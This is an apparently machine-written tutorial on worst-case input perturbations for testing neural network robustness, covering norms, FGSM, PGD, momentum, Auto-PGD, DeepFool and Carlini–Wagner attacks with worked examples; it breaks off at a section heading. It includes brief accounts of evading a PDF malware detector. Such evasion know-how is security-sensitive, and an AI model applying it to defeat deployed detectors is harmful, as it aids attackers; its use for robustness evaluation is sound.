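# Choosing worst-case input perturbations to test the robustness of neural networks

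## What counts as a worst-case perturbation

A neural network that classifies images, sounds or files can give the right answer for one input and the wrong answer for a nearly identical one. Robustness testing measures how easily this happens. A tester takes an input that the network classifies correctly, adds a small change (a perturbation) and measures how wrong the output becomes. The perturbation that matters most is the worst-case one, meaning the one of a given size that makes the output most wrong. The tester usually cannot compute it exactly for a network of realistic size, so they have to decide where to search, and testing methods differ mainly in that decision.

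### Discovery, and two reasons to test

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017 online copy of a 2013 paper), Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks. They used gradient descent on a malware detector's score, adding keywords to malicious PDF files until the detector classified them as harmless. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

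Deep image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images and produced one, barely distinguishable from the original, for every sample and network they studied. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and attributed the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour. They used this explanation to develop a fast way to compute such perturbations.

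People test neural networks against worst-case perturbations for two reasons. One is security, where an attacker wants the network to fail and the tester has to specify what the attacker knows and can change. For example, someone making a malicious PDF can easily add objects to the file but can hardly remove any without corrupting it. The other is safety, where nobody is trying to fool the network but sensors are noisy and conditions vary.

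The second purpose also needs a worst-case search, because random trials can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a system fails once in a billion random disturbances, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A determined search that finds nothing is much better evidence that noise will do no harm. A search that succeeds shows that a harmful perturbation exists, but not how often noise would produce it. A safety engineer therefore also needs to know the probability of failure, while a security engineer usually has a problem if any harmful perturbation exists.

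### The classifier, its loss and its derivatives

The input is a vector x, which for an image is the list of its pixel values. The network turns x into one score per class, the logits z₁, z₂, …, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, given the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. A more direct measure is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is negative when the prediction is wrong.

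A classifier with two inputs and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Let its logits be z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₂, and take the input (1, 0.5), whose correct class is 1. The logits are 2 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.5. Softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.82, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.20.

The input gradient lists the derivative of the loss or the margin with respect to each input. For the two-input classifier, the margin is 2x₁ − x₂ and its gradient is (2, −1), so raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the margin and raising x₂ by 0.1 subtracts 0.1. The Jacobian contains the derivatives of all the logits, with a row for each logit and a column for each input. For this classifier it is diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

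With these derivatives a tester can replace the network near x by a straight-line approximation, the first-order Taylor expansion. For a perturbation δ, with g for the margin, ∇g for its gradient and J for the Jacobian:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ

This replacement is called linearisation. It is exact for the two-input classifier, which is already linear. For a deep network it is accurate only when δ is small enough, and how small δ must be varies between networks.

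To compute a gradient directly, the tester needs white-box access, which means knowing the architecture and all the weights. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and see the scores, or sometimes just the predicted class. In between is what Biggio and Roli call gray-box access, where the attacker knows roughly what kind of model it is, trains a substitute on similar data and attacks the substitute. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, using labels from the target detector, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge. People who test their own network have white-box access and little reason not to use it, since, as Carlini and colleagues observe, robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

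### How large is a perturbation?

"Small" is usually defined using a p-norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ as special cases. The last column of the table shows the value of each norm for the perturbation δ = (−0.3, 0.4).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (−0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of inputs that change | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.5 |
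| ℓ∞ | largest change to any single input | 0.4 |

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the tester allows. An ℓ∞ budget on an image lets every pixel change by up to ε, while an ℓ0 budget lets a few pixels change by any amount. A result in one norm may not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a network that withstands perturbations spread over the whole input may be much weaker against changes to a few parts of it. None of these norms tracks human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which uses three of them. The argument for using them anyway is that they make the question precise, and that a network that fails within such a simple budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

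### Two optimisation problems

Testers ask two questions, and published results are easy to misread if one mixes them up. The first fixes the budget and asks for the most harm:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, and the solution is the worst-case perturbation. The other question fixes the harm and asks for the smallest cause:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the network predicting some class other than y at x + δ

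Its solution is the minimal perturbation. Both problems often have additional constraints, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. Either one can also be targeted, meaning the tester chooses in advance which wrong class the network should output, as Szegedy and colleagues did.

For the two-input classifier, the margin falls fastest in the ℓ2 norm when the input moves directly against the margin gradient, at a rate of √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance. With a budget of 0.5, the worst-case perturbation is about (−0.45, 0.22), which cuts the margin from 1.5 to 0.38 and leaves the prediction unchanged. The minimal perturbation has length 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives the general formula for the minimal perturbation of a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, which is −f(x)w/‖w‖². With the margin as the score, this is −1.5·(2, −1)/5 = (−0.6, 0.3). It moves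 the input to (0.4, 0.8), where both logits equal 0.8 and any further movement in the same direction changes the predicted class.

In the ℓ∞ norm, by contrast, a budget of 0.5 is enough to reach that tie, because the perturbation (−0.5, 0.5) moves the input to (0.5, 1), where both logits equal 1. A budget therefore means little unless its norm is also given.

Any budget larger than an input's minimal distance is enough to change its class. The true robust accuracy at budget ε is therefore the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose minimal distance exceeds ε. Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve, so minimal perturbations determine the whole curve, while the fixed-budget problem gives one point on it. However, a minimal perturbation stops at the boundary between classes, whereas a fixed-budget perturbation can go further and cause a more severe error.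 Biggio and colleagues preferred the fixed-budget version because a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly.

The worst-case perturbation also depends on how harm is measured. With two classes, a higher cross-entropy loss always means a lower margin, but with three classes the two measures can disagree. Suppose the correct logit is 0. If a perturbation leaves the two rival logits at −0.1 each, the prediction is still right and the loss is 1.03. If another leaves them at 0.1 and −5, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.75. A tester who ranks perturbations by cross-entropy would therefore pick the one that leaves the prediction correct. Any claim to have found the worst case must specify the measure of harm used, especially for networks that forecast or simulate, since they don't output classes.

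### Why deep networks make both problems hard

Neither of the two problems is convex for a deep network, so a local optimum may not be a global one. A search can therefore stop improving before it finds the worst-case perturbation.

Finding the minimal perturbation is a non-convex problem even for a linear classifier with many classes. *DeepFool* (2015) describes the region around an input where such a classifier's prediction stays the same as a convex polyhedron, with its faces on the boundaries with rival classes. The perturbation has to move the input out of the polyhedron, and the set of points outside it is not convex. Solving the problem still takes little computation in this case, because it is enough to compute the distance to the boundary with each rival class and keep the shortest.

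That remedy doesn't work for deep networks. Most modern networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units gives the network a different linear formula. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that n units can split the problem into as many as 2ⁿ linear cases. They worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which could produce up to about 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice, their solver could ignore many of the units, but they also prove that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so we shouldn't expect an exact method that is always fast.

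A single ReLU unit can cause a search that follows the slope to miss the worst-case perturbation. Suppose a network has one input, its margin after a perturbation δ is 1 + 0.5δ − 4·max(0, δ − 0.5), and |δ| can be at most 1. At δ = 0 the margin decreases to the left, so the search goes left and stops at δ = −1, where the margin is 0.5 and the prediction is still correct. To the right, the margin first rises to 1.25 but then drops to −0.5 at δ = 1, where the network misclassifies the input.

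Early evidence on how often this happens in real networks was encouraging. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent, a repeated gradient search, from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The searches ended at many points that were far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image, yet had similar losses. They took this as a sign that gradient search solves the fixed-budget problem well enough in practice, but acknowledged that isolated and much worse perturbations might exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

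### Evidence that runs one way

In this literature, an attack is any procedure that searches for a harmful perturbation. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the perturbed input, but a failed attack leaves open whether no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation the tester tried, is therefore either equal to the true value or too high, and so is the measured distance to the nearest misclassification.

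A formal certificate proves that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction for a given input. That size can underestimate the true minimal distance but cannot exceed it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives a simple certificate. If the margin can change by at most K per unit of distance (K is a Lipschitz constant), no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by K changes the prediction.

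The two-input classifier shows both kinds of error, again in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose one tester knows only that z₁ changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and z₂ by at most 1. The margin then changes by at most 3 per unit, so the certificate covers every perturbation smaller than 1.5/3 = 0.5. Another tester runs a crude attack that alters only x₁ and reaches the class boundary at a distance of 0.75. The true minimal distance, 0.67, lies between these figures. The gap between certificate and attack can be far wider for large networks, because tight certificates take a lot of computation.

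Failed attacks have misled researchers from the start. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers, but only because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient search stopped after a few steps. Adding a term that drew the search towards the features of legitimate files allowed it to continue.

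Defensive distillation is a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images with the defence in place.

Projected gradient descent has overestimated robustness too. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares it with a different search method on a digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, and the two estimates of robust accuracy differ by more than 22%. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when the search was more thorough. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to try as hard as they can to break it before they believe in it.

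## Directions taken from the gradient

Following the input gradient is the least compute-intensive way to find a harmful perturbation. One forward pass computes the network's output, and one backward pass computes how the loss or margin changes with each input. For an exactly linear network, the gradient alone would determine the worst-case perturbation. Most attacks on deep networks start from that linear solution and correct it as the gradient changes.

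### The best single step

Let v be the gradient of the harm. This is the gradient of the loss or, for a tester who works with the margin, minus the margin gradient. Under linearisation a perturbation δ adds v·δ = Σvᵢδᵢ to the harm, so the fixed-budget problem becomes:

maximise v·δ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

With an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so no term of the sum can exceed ε|vᵢ|. Setting δᵢ = ε·sign(vᵢ) reaches that limit in every term, for a total gain of ε‖v‖₁.

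The dot product v·δ equals the length of v times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, it is therefore largest when δ points along v and has length ε. This gives δ = εv/‖v‖₂ and a gain of ε‖v‖₂.

With an ℓ1 constraint, the absolute changes to the inputs can add up to at most ε, and each unit of change to input i yields a gain of |vᵢ|. The tester gets the largest gain, ε‖v‖∞, by changing only the input with the largest |vᵢ|.

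In every case the gain is ε times the gradient's norm, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. Hölder's inequality gives the general rule, v·δ ≤ ‖v‖_q‖δ‖ₚ with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The same rule solves the minimal-perturbation problem for a two-class linear classifier, where the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient.

The two-input classifier from the previous section has a margin of 1.5 at (1, 0.5) and a margin gradient of (2, −1), so v = (−2, 1).

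| Norm of the budget | Best direction | Fall in margin per unit of budget | Distance to the boundary | Perturbation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0.75 | (−0.75, 0) |
| ℓ2 | (−0.89, 0.45) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.671 | (−0.6, 0.3) |
| ℓ∞ | (−1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Changing only x₁, which required a distance of 0.75, was therefore a poor attack in the ℓ2 norm but the best possible one in the ℓ1 norm.

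In high dimensions, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ directions can differ noticeably. The cosine of the angle between the gradient v and sign(v) is ‖v‖₁/(√n‖v‖₂), where n is the number of inputs. If the entries of v follow a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine is about 0.8 and the angle about 37°, however many inputs there are. A sign perturbation scaled to an ℓ2 budget then gives only about 80% of the gain from the ℓ2 direction, so a comparison between attacks can depend on the norm the tester uses to measure them.

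The ℓ∞ solution, applied to the loss, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

To push the input towards a chosen wrong class, the tester computes the loss for that class and subtracts the sign of its gradient instead. The ℓ2 version, which adds εv/‖v‖₂, is usually called the fast gradient method.

With two classes, the loss and the margin give the same direction. In the running example the gradient of the cross-entropy is (−0.36, 0.18), which is just a shorter version of (−2, 1). With more classes the directions can differ, as the formula for the cross-entropy gradient makes clear:

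∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

Here p stands for the softmax probabilities. The loss gradient combines contributions from all the other classes, weighted by their current probabilities, whereas the margin gradient uses only the most probable of them. The formula also shows that the loss gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1, which is why some attacks use other loss functions.

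### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from an argument about why adversarial examples exist, which starts with the precision of the input. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its output when every pixel changes by less than that.

A perturbation η changes the value of a linear unit with weights w by w·η. By the ℓ∞ derivation, the largest possible change is ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn for n inputs with average absolute weight m. For a fixed m, this change grows in proportion to n, even though the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation does not depend on n. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the largest change is only 0.03 for a 28 × 28 digit image, which has 784 inputs. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs, it is 5.9, easily enough to overturn a typical margin.

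This step assumes that the average weight, m, stays the same as inputs are added. If m shrinks as 1/√n, the effect grows only as √n, and if m shrinks as 1/n, the effect doesn't grow at all. The argument shows that a linear model can be vulnerable in high dimensions, but how vulnerable a particular model is depends on its weights.

The last premise extends the argument from linear units to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers design ReLUs and similar components to behave almost linearly, and tune networks with S-shaped units so that the units stay mostly in their near-linear range, because this makes training easier. A perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should therefore damage a deep network too.

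Their experiments support this conclusion. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, because the model is linear. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Plots of a maxout network's logits against ε along the FGSM direction visibly consisted of straight segments, and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of ε.

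"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests its linear explanation on models that are far from linear. A radial basis function network, which predicts a class confidently only near a stored point, misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those errors was just 1.2%. This fits the linear explanation reasonably well, though the model families being compared also differ in other ways.

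*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the last premise more directly, by examining the linear pieces of a network between an input and its perturbed version. If the premise held exactly, the input and its perturbed version would lie on the same piece. They didn't, and the network was significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

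That conclusion is right about exact linearity, but FGSM can succeed if the gradient at the starting point merely remains a useful guide across the whole budget. This weaker condition holds for some networks and budgets but not others. A function can change slope many times along a path and still rise overall at close to its initial rate, provided the changes are small or cancel out. The number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes between them. One-step attacks fail on strongly curved losses, but Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where a longer search did.

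### Taking many small steps

The obvious remedy for a changing slope is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start and a projection, which returns the perturbation to the budget whenever a step takes it outside:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ₀ at random from within the budget.
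2. Compute the gradient v at x + δₜ.
3. Move by a step size α in the best direction for the chosen norm, which for ℓ∞ means adding α·sign(v).
4. Project the result. In ℓ∞ this means cutting every entry of δ back to between −ε and ε, and in ℓ2 it means shortening δ to length ε if it is longer. Pixels outside the valid range also go back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

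Suppose a tester attacks the two-input classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, a step size of 0.2 and a random start at δ₀ = (0.3, −0.2). The next perturbations are (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.4). The fourth step would give (−0.5, 0.6), which the projection clips to (−0.5, 0.5), the exact solution. I-FGSM needs no projection if it starts at the original input and takes T steps of size ε/T. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD needs one because its start is random and its step size is not limited to ε/T.

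Iterating does not strengthen an attack on a linear classifier, but it clearly does on networks with some resistance. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD-perturbed images, a defence called adversarial training, and tested it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A tester who used only FGSM would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Attacks on undefended networks rarely need iteration. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

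The random start matters when the slope at the original input leads the search away from a misclassification. In the one-input ReLU example from the previous section, a search from δ = 0 went left and missed the misclassification at δ = 1. A search that starts to the right of 0.5 finds it, as a quarter of random starts between −1 and 1 do.

### Momentum

Sign steps are also sensitive to small fluctuations, because an entry of the gradient that wavers around zero makes the corresponding input move back and forth by the full step size. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this with the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It keeps a running total a of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

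aₜ₊₁ = μaₜ + vₜ/‖vₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(aₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. The method divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm because gradients from different steps vary widely in magnitude, and the largest would otherwise dominate the total.

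Suppose three successive gradients, after this division, are (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). Plain sign steps move the second input up, down and up again, for a net change of one step. With μ = 1 the running totals are (0.7, 0.3), (1.5, 0.1) and (2.2, 0.4), so the second input moves up all three times.

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, using an ℓ∞ budget of 16 out of 255, ten steps and μ = 1. The attacks used the gradients of Inception v3, an image classifier. FGSM succeeded against that network on 72.3% of the images, and I-FGSM and MI-FGSM succeeded on all of them. Dong and colleagues then gave the same perturbed images to a different network, Inception v4, where FGSM succeeded on 28.2%, I-FGSM on 22.8% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%.

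Their explanation is that plain iteration ends up exploiting quirks of the network it attacks, while momentum steadies the search and directs it towards weaknesses that networks share. They did measure greater similarity between successive steps with momentum. They also mention a simpler possibility, that steadier steps produce larger perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. Either way, these figures show a gain for black-box testing. They show little about momentum in white-box testing, because I-FGSM had already succeeded on every image at this budget.

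### Choosing the step size automatically

PGD's result can depend heavily on the step size α. A large step crosses the allowed region quickly but cannot settle on a maximum of the loss, while a small one may take the whole run to climb towards the nearest maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that runs with a fixed step size levelled off after a few iterations, and that extra iterations did not make up for a badly chosen step size. Their method, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows.

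The first step size is 2ε, the full width of an ℓ∞ budget, so a single step can cross from one side of the allowed region to the other. Each update also includes momentum, with a weight of 0.75 on the new gradient step and 0.25 on the previous move. At certain checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss;
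- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point it has visited. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run, and each later interval is shorter than the last by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, the step size stays at 2ε if at least 17 of the 22 steps increased the loss and the second condition does not apply. Otherwise it falls to ε. Because the schedule scales with the length of the run, the tester only has to choose the number of steps.

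Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

Auto-PGD improved modestly on PGD, leaving an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best single PGD setting. For these networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with the negative margin lowered Auto-PGD's figure to 49.46% and PGD's to 50.42%. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is probably that it removes a setting that testers can get badly wrong, and that someone proposing a defence has little incentive to get right.

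### Stepping to the boundary

FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and Auto-PGD all address the fixed-budget problem. *DeepFool* instead looks for the minimal perturbation. It linearises the network at the current point, uses the closed-form solution for a linear classifier to move to the linearised boundary, and repeats from there until the predicted class changes.

With several classes, each round computes the gap between the logit of every other class k and that of the original class, along with the gradient of this gap. The estimated distance to class k is the absolute gap divided by the ℓ2 norm of its gradient. The algorithm steps towards the class with the shortest estimated distance, which may be a different class in the next round. To measure distance in another norm, the algorithm divides by the dual norm of the gradient instead. The ℓ∞ version, for example, divides by the ℓ1 norm, and its step follows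 the sign of the gradient.

With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, if a network has one input, a margin of x² − 1 and an original input of x = 3, the boundary is at x = 1, a distance of 2 away. The margin is 8 and the slope is 6, so the first step is 8/6 = 1.33. The next two steps, 0.53 and 0.13, bring the input to 1.008. Because the search can approach the boundary without crossing it, the algorithm lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, which here brings x to 0.97 and changes the class.

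If the margin bends the other way, the method overshoots. For a margin of 4 − x² at x = 1, the boundary is 1 away, but the first step has length 1.5. The search stops because the class has changed, and it reports a distance 50% too large. *DeepFool* acknowledges that its procedure is greedy and may miss the minimal perturbation.

In experiments, DeepFool's search typically needed fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.19% of the size of the image, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favors DeepFool because FGSM used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and because a sign perturbation is inefficient in the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, which suits FGSM better, DeepFool's perturbations were still two to three times smaller on the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested.

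Loose estimates of distance can also distort conclusions about training. *DeepFool* fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images and measured its robustness with both attacks. FGSM's estimates exaggerated the effect of the training and did not show that the network had become less robust after the first round.

### Trading distance against misclassification

Carlini and Wagner also look for the minimal perturbation, but turn the requirement that the class must change into a penalty. Szegedy and colleagues had used a penalty too, with cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner compared several alternatives and found that the choice greatly affected how well the attack worked. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the resulting ℓ2 attack, which for a target class t amounts to:

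minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) over δ

f(x′) = max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the penalty f is positive while some other class scores higher than the target, and zero once the target leads. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by at least κ, which produces a more confident error with a larger perturbation. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel of x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for every w, and searches over w without constraints.

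The constant c sets the weight given to misclassification relative to distance. For the two-input classifier, with class 2 as the target and κ = 0, the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(1.5 + 2δ₁ − δ₂, 0). As long as the margin is positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives δ = (−c, c/2) and leaves a margin of 1.5 − 2.5c. At c = 0.3 the margin is 0.75, half its original value, and the prediction is unchanged. At c = 0.6 the solution reaches the boundary at (−0.6, 0.3), the minimal perturbation from the closed-form solution. A larger c gives the same solution in this linear case, but in a deep network a large c can lead the search to a distant misclassified point when a nearer one exists.

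Attackers therefore look for the smallest c that works. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library for such tests, uses binary search. It raises c when the attack fails and lowers it when the attack succeeds, running a complete minimisation for each value of c.

Stopping these minimisations too early can make a network look more robust than it is. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) ran the attack on networks whose weights and activations take only two values. With 10 to 100 iterations, adversarial training seemed to make these networks considerably more robust. At 1,000 iterations, the number Carlini and Wagner recommend, the advantage had shrunk to within random error.

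Carlini and Wagner's loss can also be used without the rest of their method. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with this loss in place of cross-entropy and labelled the results "CW", although their version searches within a fixed perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest perturbation. A robustness figure "under the CW attack" may therefore come from either procedure.

### Counting the cost

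Comparing attacks by their number of iterations is unfair, because one attack's iteration can involve far more computation than another's. Scionis and colleagues instead count queries, meaning forward plus backward passes. The table gives this count for a single input.

| Attack | Problem it addresses | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | fixed budget | 2 |
| PGD | fixed budget | 2 per step, for every start |
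| MI-FGSM | fixed budget | 2 per step |
| Auto-PGD | fixed budget | 2 per step |
| DeepFool | minimal perturbation | 1 forward pass per round, plus 1 backward pass per class |
| Carlini–Wagner | minimal perturbation | 2 per iteration, for every value of c and every target |

A hundred steps of PGD or Auto-PGD take 200 queries. Three rounds of DeepFool take 33 on a ten-class network, but would take about 3,000 on a network with 1,000 classes unless the tester considered only the highest-scoring alternatives to the predicted class. A Carlini–Wagner attack with 1,000 iterations and ten values of c needs 20,000 queries for one target, and 180,000 for all nine wrong classes of a ten-class network.

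A tester plotting the whole robustness curve needs to run a minimal-perturbation attack only once on each input, but has to repeat a fixed-budget attack for every ε on the plot.

An attack's strength also depends on its implementation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same query limit. They found that implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and identified five programming errors. Many implementations also returned the last point visited instead of the best one. A tester can correct this without extra queries by recording the best result during the search.

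### Restarts and targeted runs

A tester who can run more queries can repeat a search from new random starts and count an input as robust only if every search fails. In the one-input ReLU example, a single start succeeds with probability 1/4, so the probability that all starts fail is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, for ten starts and 0.3% for twenty. The chance of success per start can be far lower in high dimensions. If a search had to start in the right quarter of the range for each of ten inputs at once, only about one start in a million would succeed.

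Mądry and colleagues measured the benefit on a digit classifier that they had adversarially trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, targeted | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Using twenty starts instead of one lowered the figure by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 points with 100, but took twenty times the computation. This is consistent with the finding that searches from different starts end at similar losses, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the prediction for an input already near the boundary. The extra starts probably changed the predictions for inputs of this kind.

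Targeted runs vary the search more deliberately than random restarts do. An untargeted search tends to raise the logit of whichever wrong class leads at the start, which may not be a class whose logit can exceed the correct one within the perturbation budget. Suppose the correct logit is always 0 and two wrong classes, A and B, have logits −0.5 − 0.4δ and −3 + 3.5δ, with |δ| at most 1. At δ = 0, A has the higher logit of the two, so a search on the margin decreases δ and stops at δ = −1, where A's logit is only −0.1. A search targeting B increases δ and finds a misclassification at δ = 1, where B's logit is 0.5. A random restart on the margin would also find it, but only if it started above δ = 0.64, which happens 18% of the time.

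When the aim is to find any error, the target class only steers the search. Scionis and colleagues note that a run still succeeds if it misses its target but ends in another wrong class. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for targeting every class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input.

Attacking every wrong class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Croce and Hein use nine targets with 100 steps each, which covers all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and takes 1,800 queries. On ImageNet, nine targets leave 990 wrong classes untried, and Carlini and Wagner tried only a random sample of 100 wrong classes.

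Measurements by Scionis and colleagues suggest that extra queries still help if they are not all used to prolong the same search. They capped each attack at 1,000 queries and had an algorithm divide a total budget among many minimal-perturbation attacks. The algorithm gave some attacks only 100 to 200 queries because running them longer rarely improved the perturbation. The resulting combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 8 of 13 defended networks in the ℓ1 norm with 4,000 queries per input, and on all 13 with 12,000.

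## Directions taken from singular vectors and Fisher information

Gradient attacks use a loss or a margin, so the tester has to know the correct class. A tester can instead look for the perturbation that changes the output most. If the network is linearised and the perturbation has a fixed ℓ2 budget, the solution is the leading singular vector of the Jacobian. This direction suits networks that don't output classes, and it describes a network's sensitivity independently of any particular attack. For a classifier, however, a large change in the logits may not cause a wrong prediction.

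### The direction that moves the output furthest

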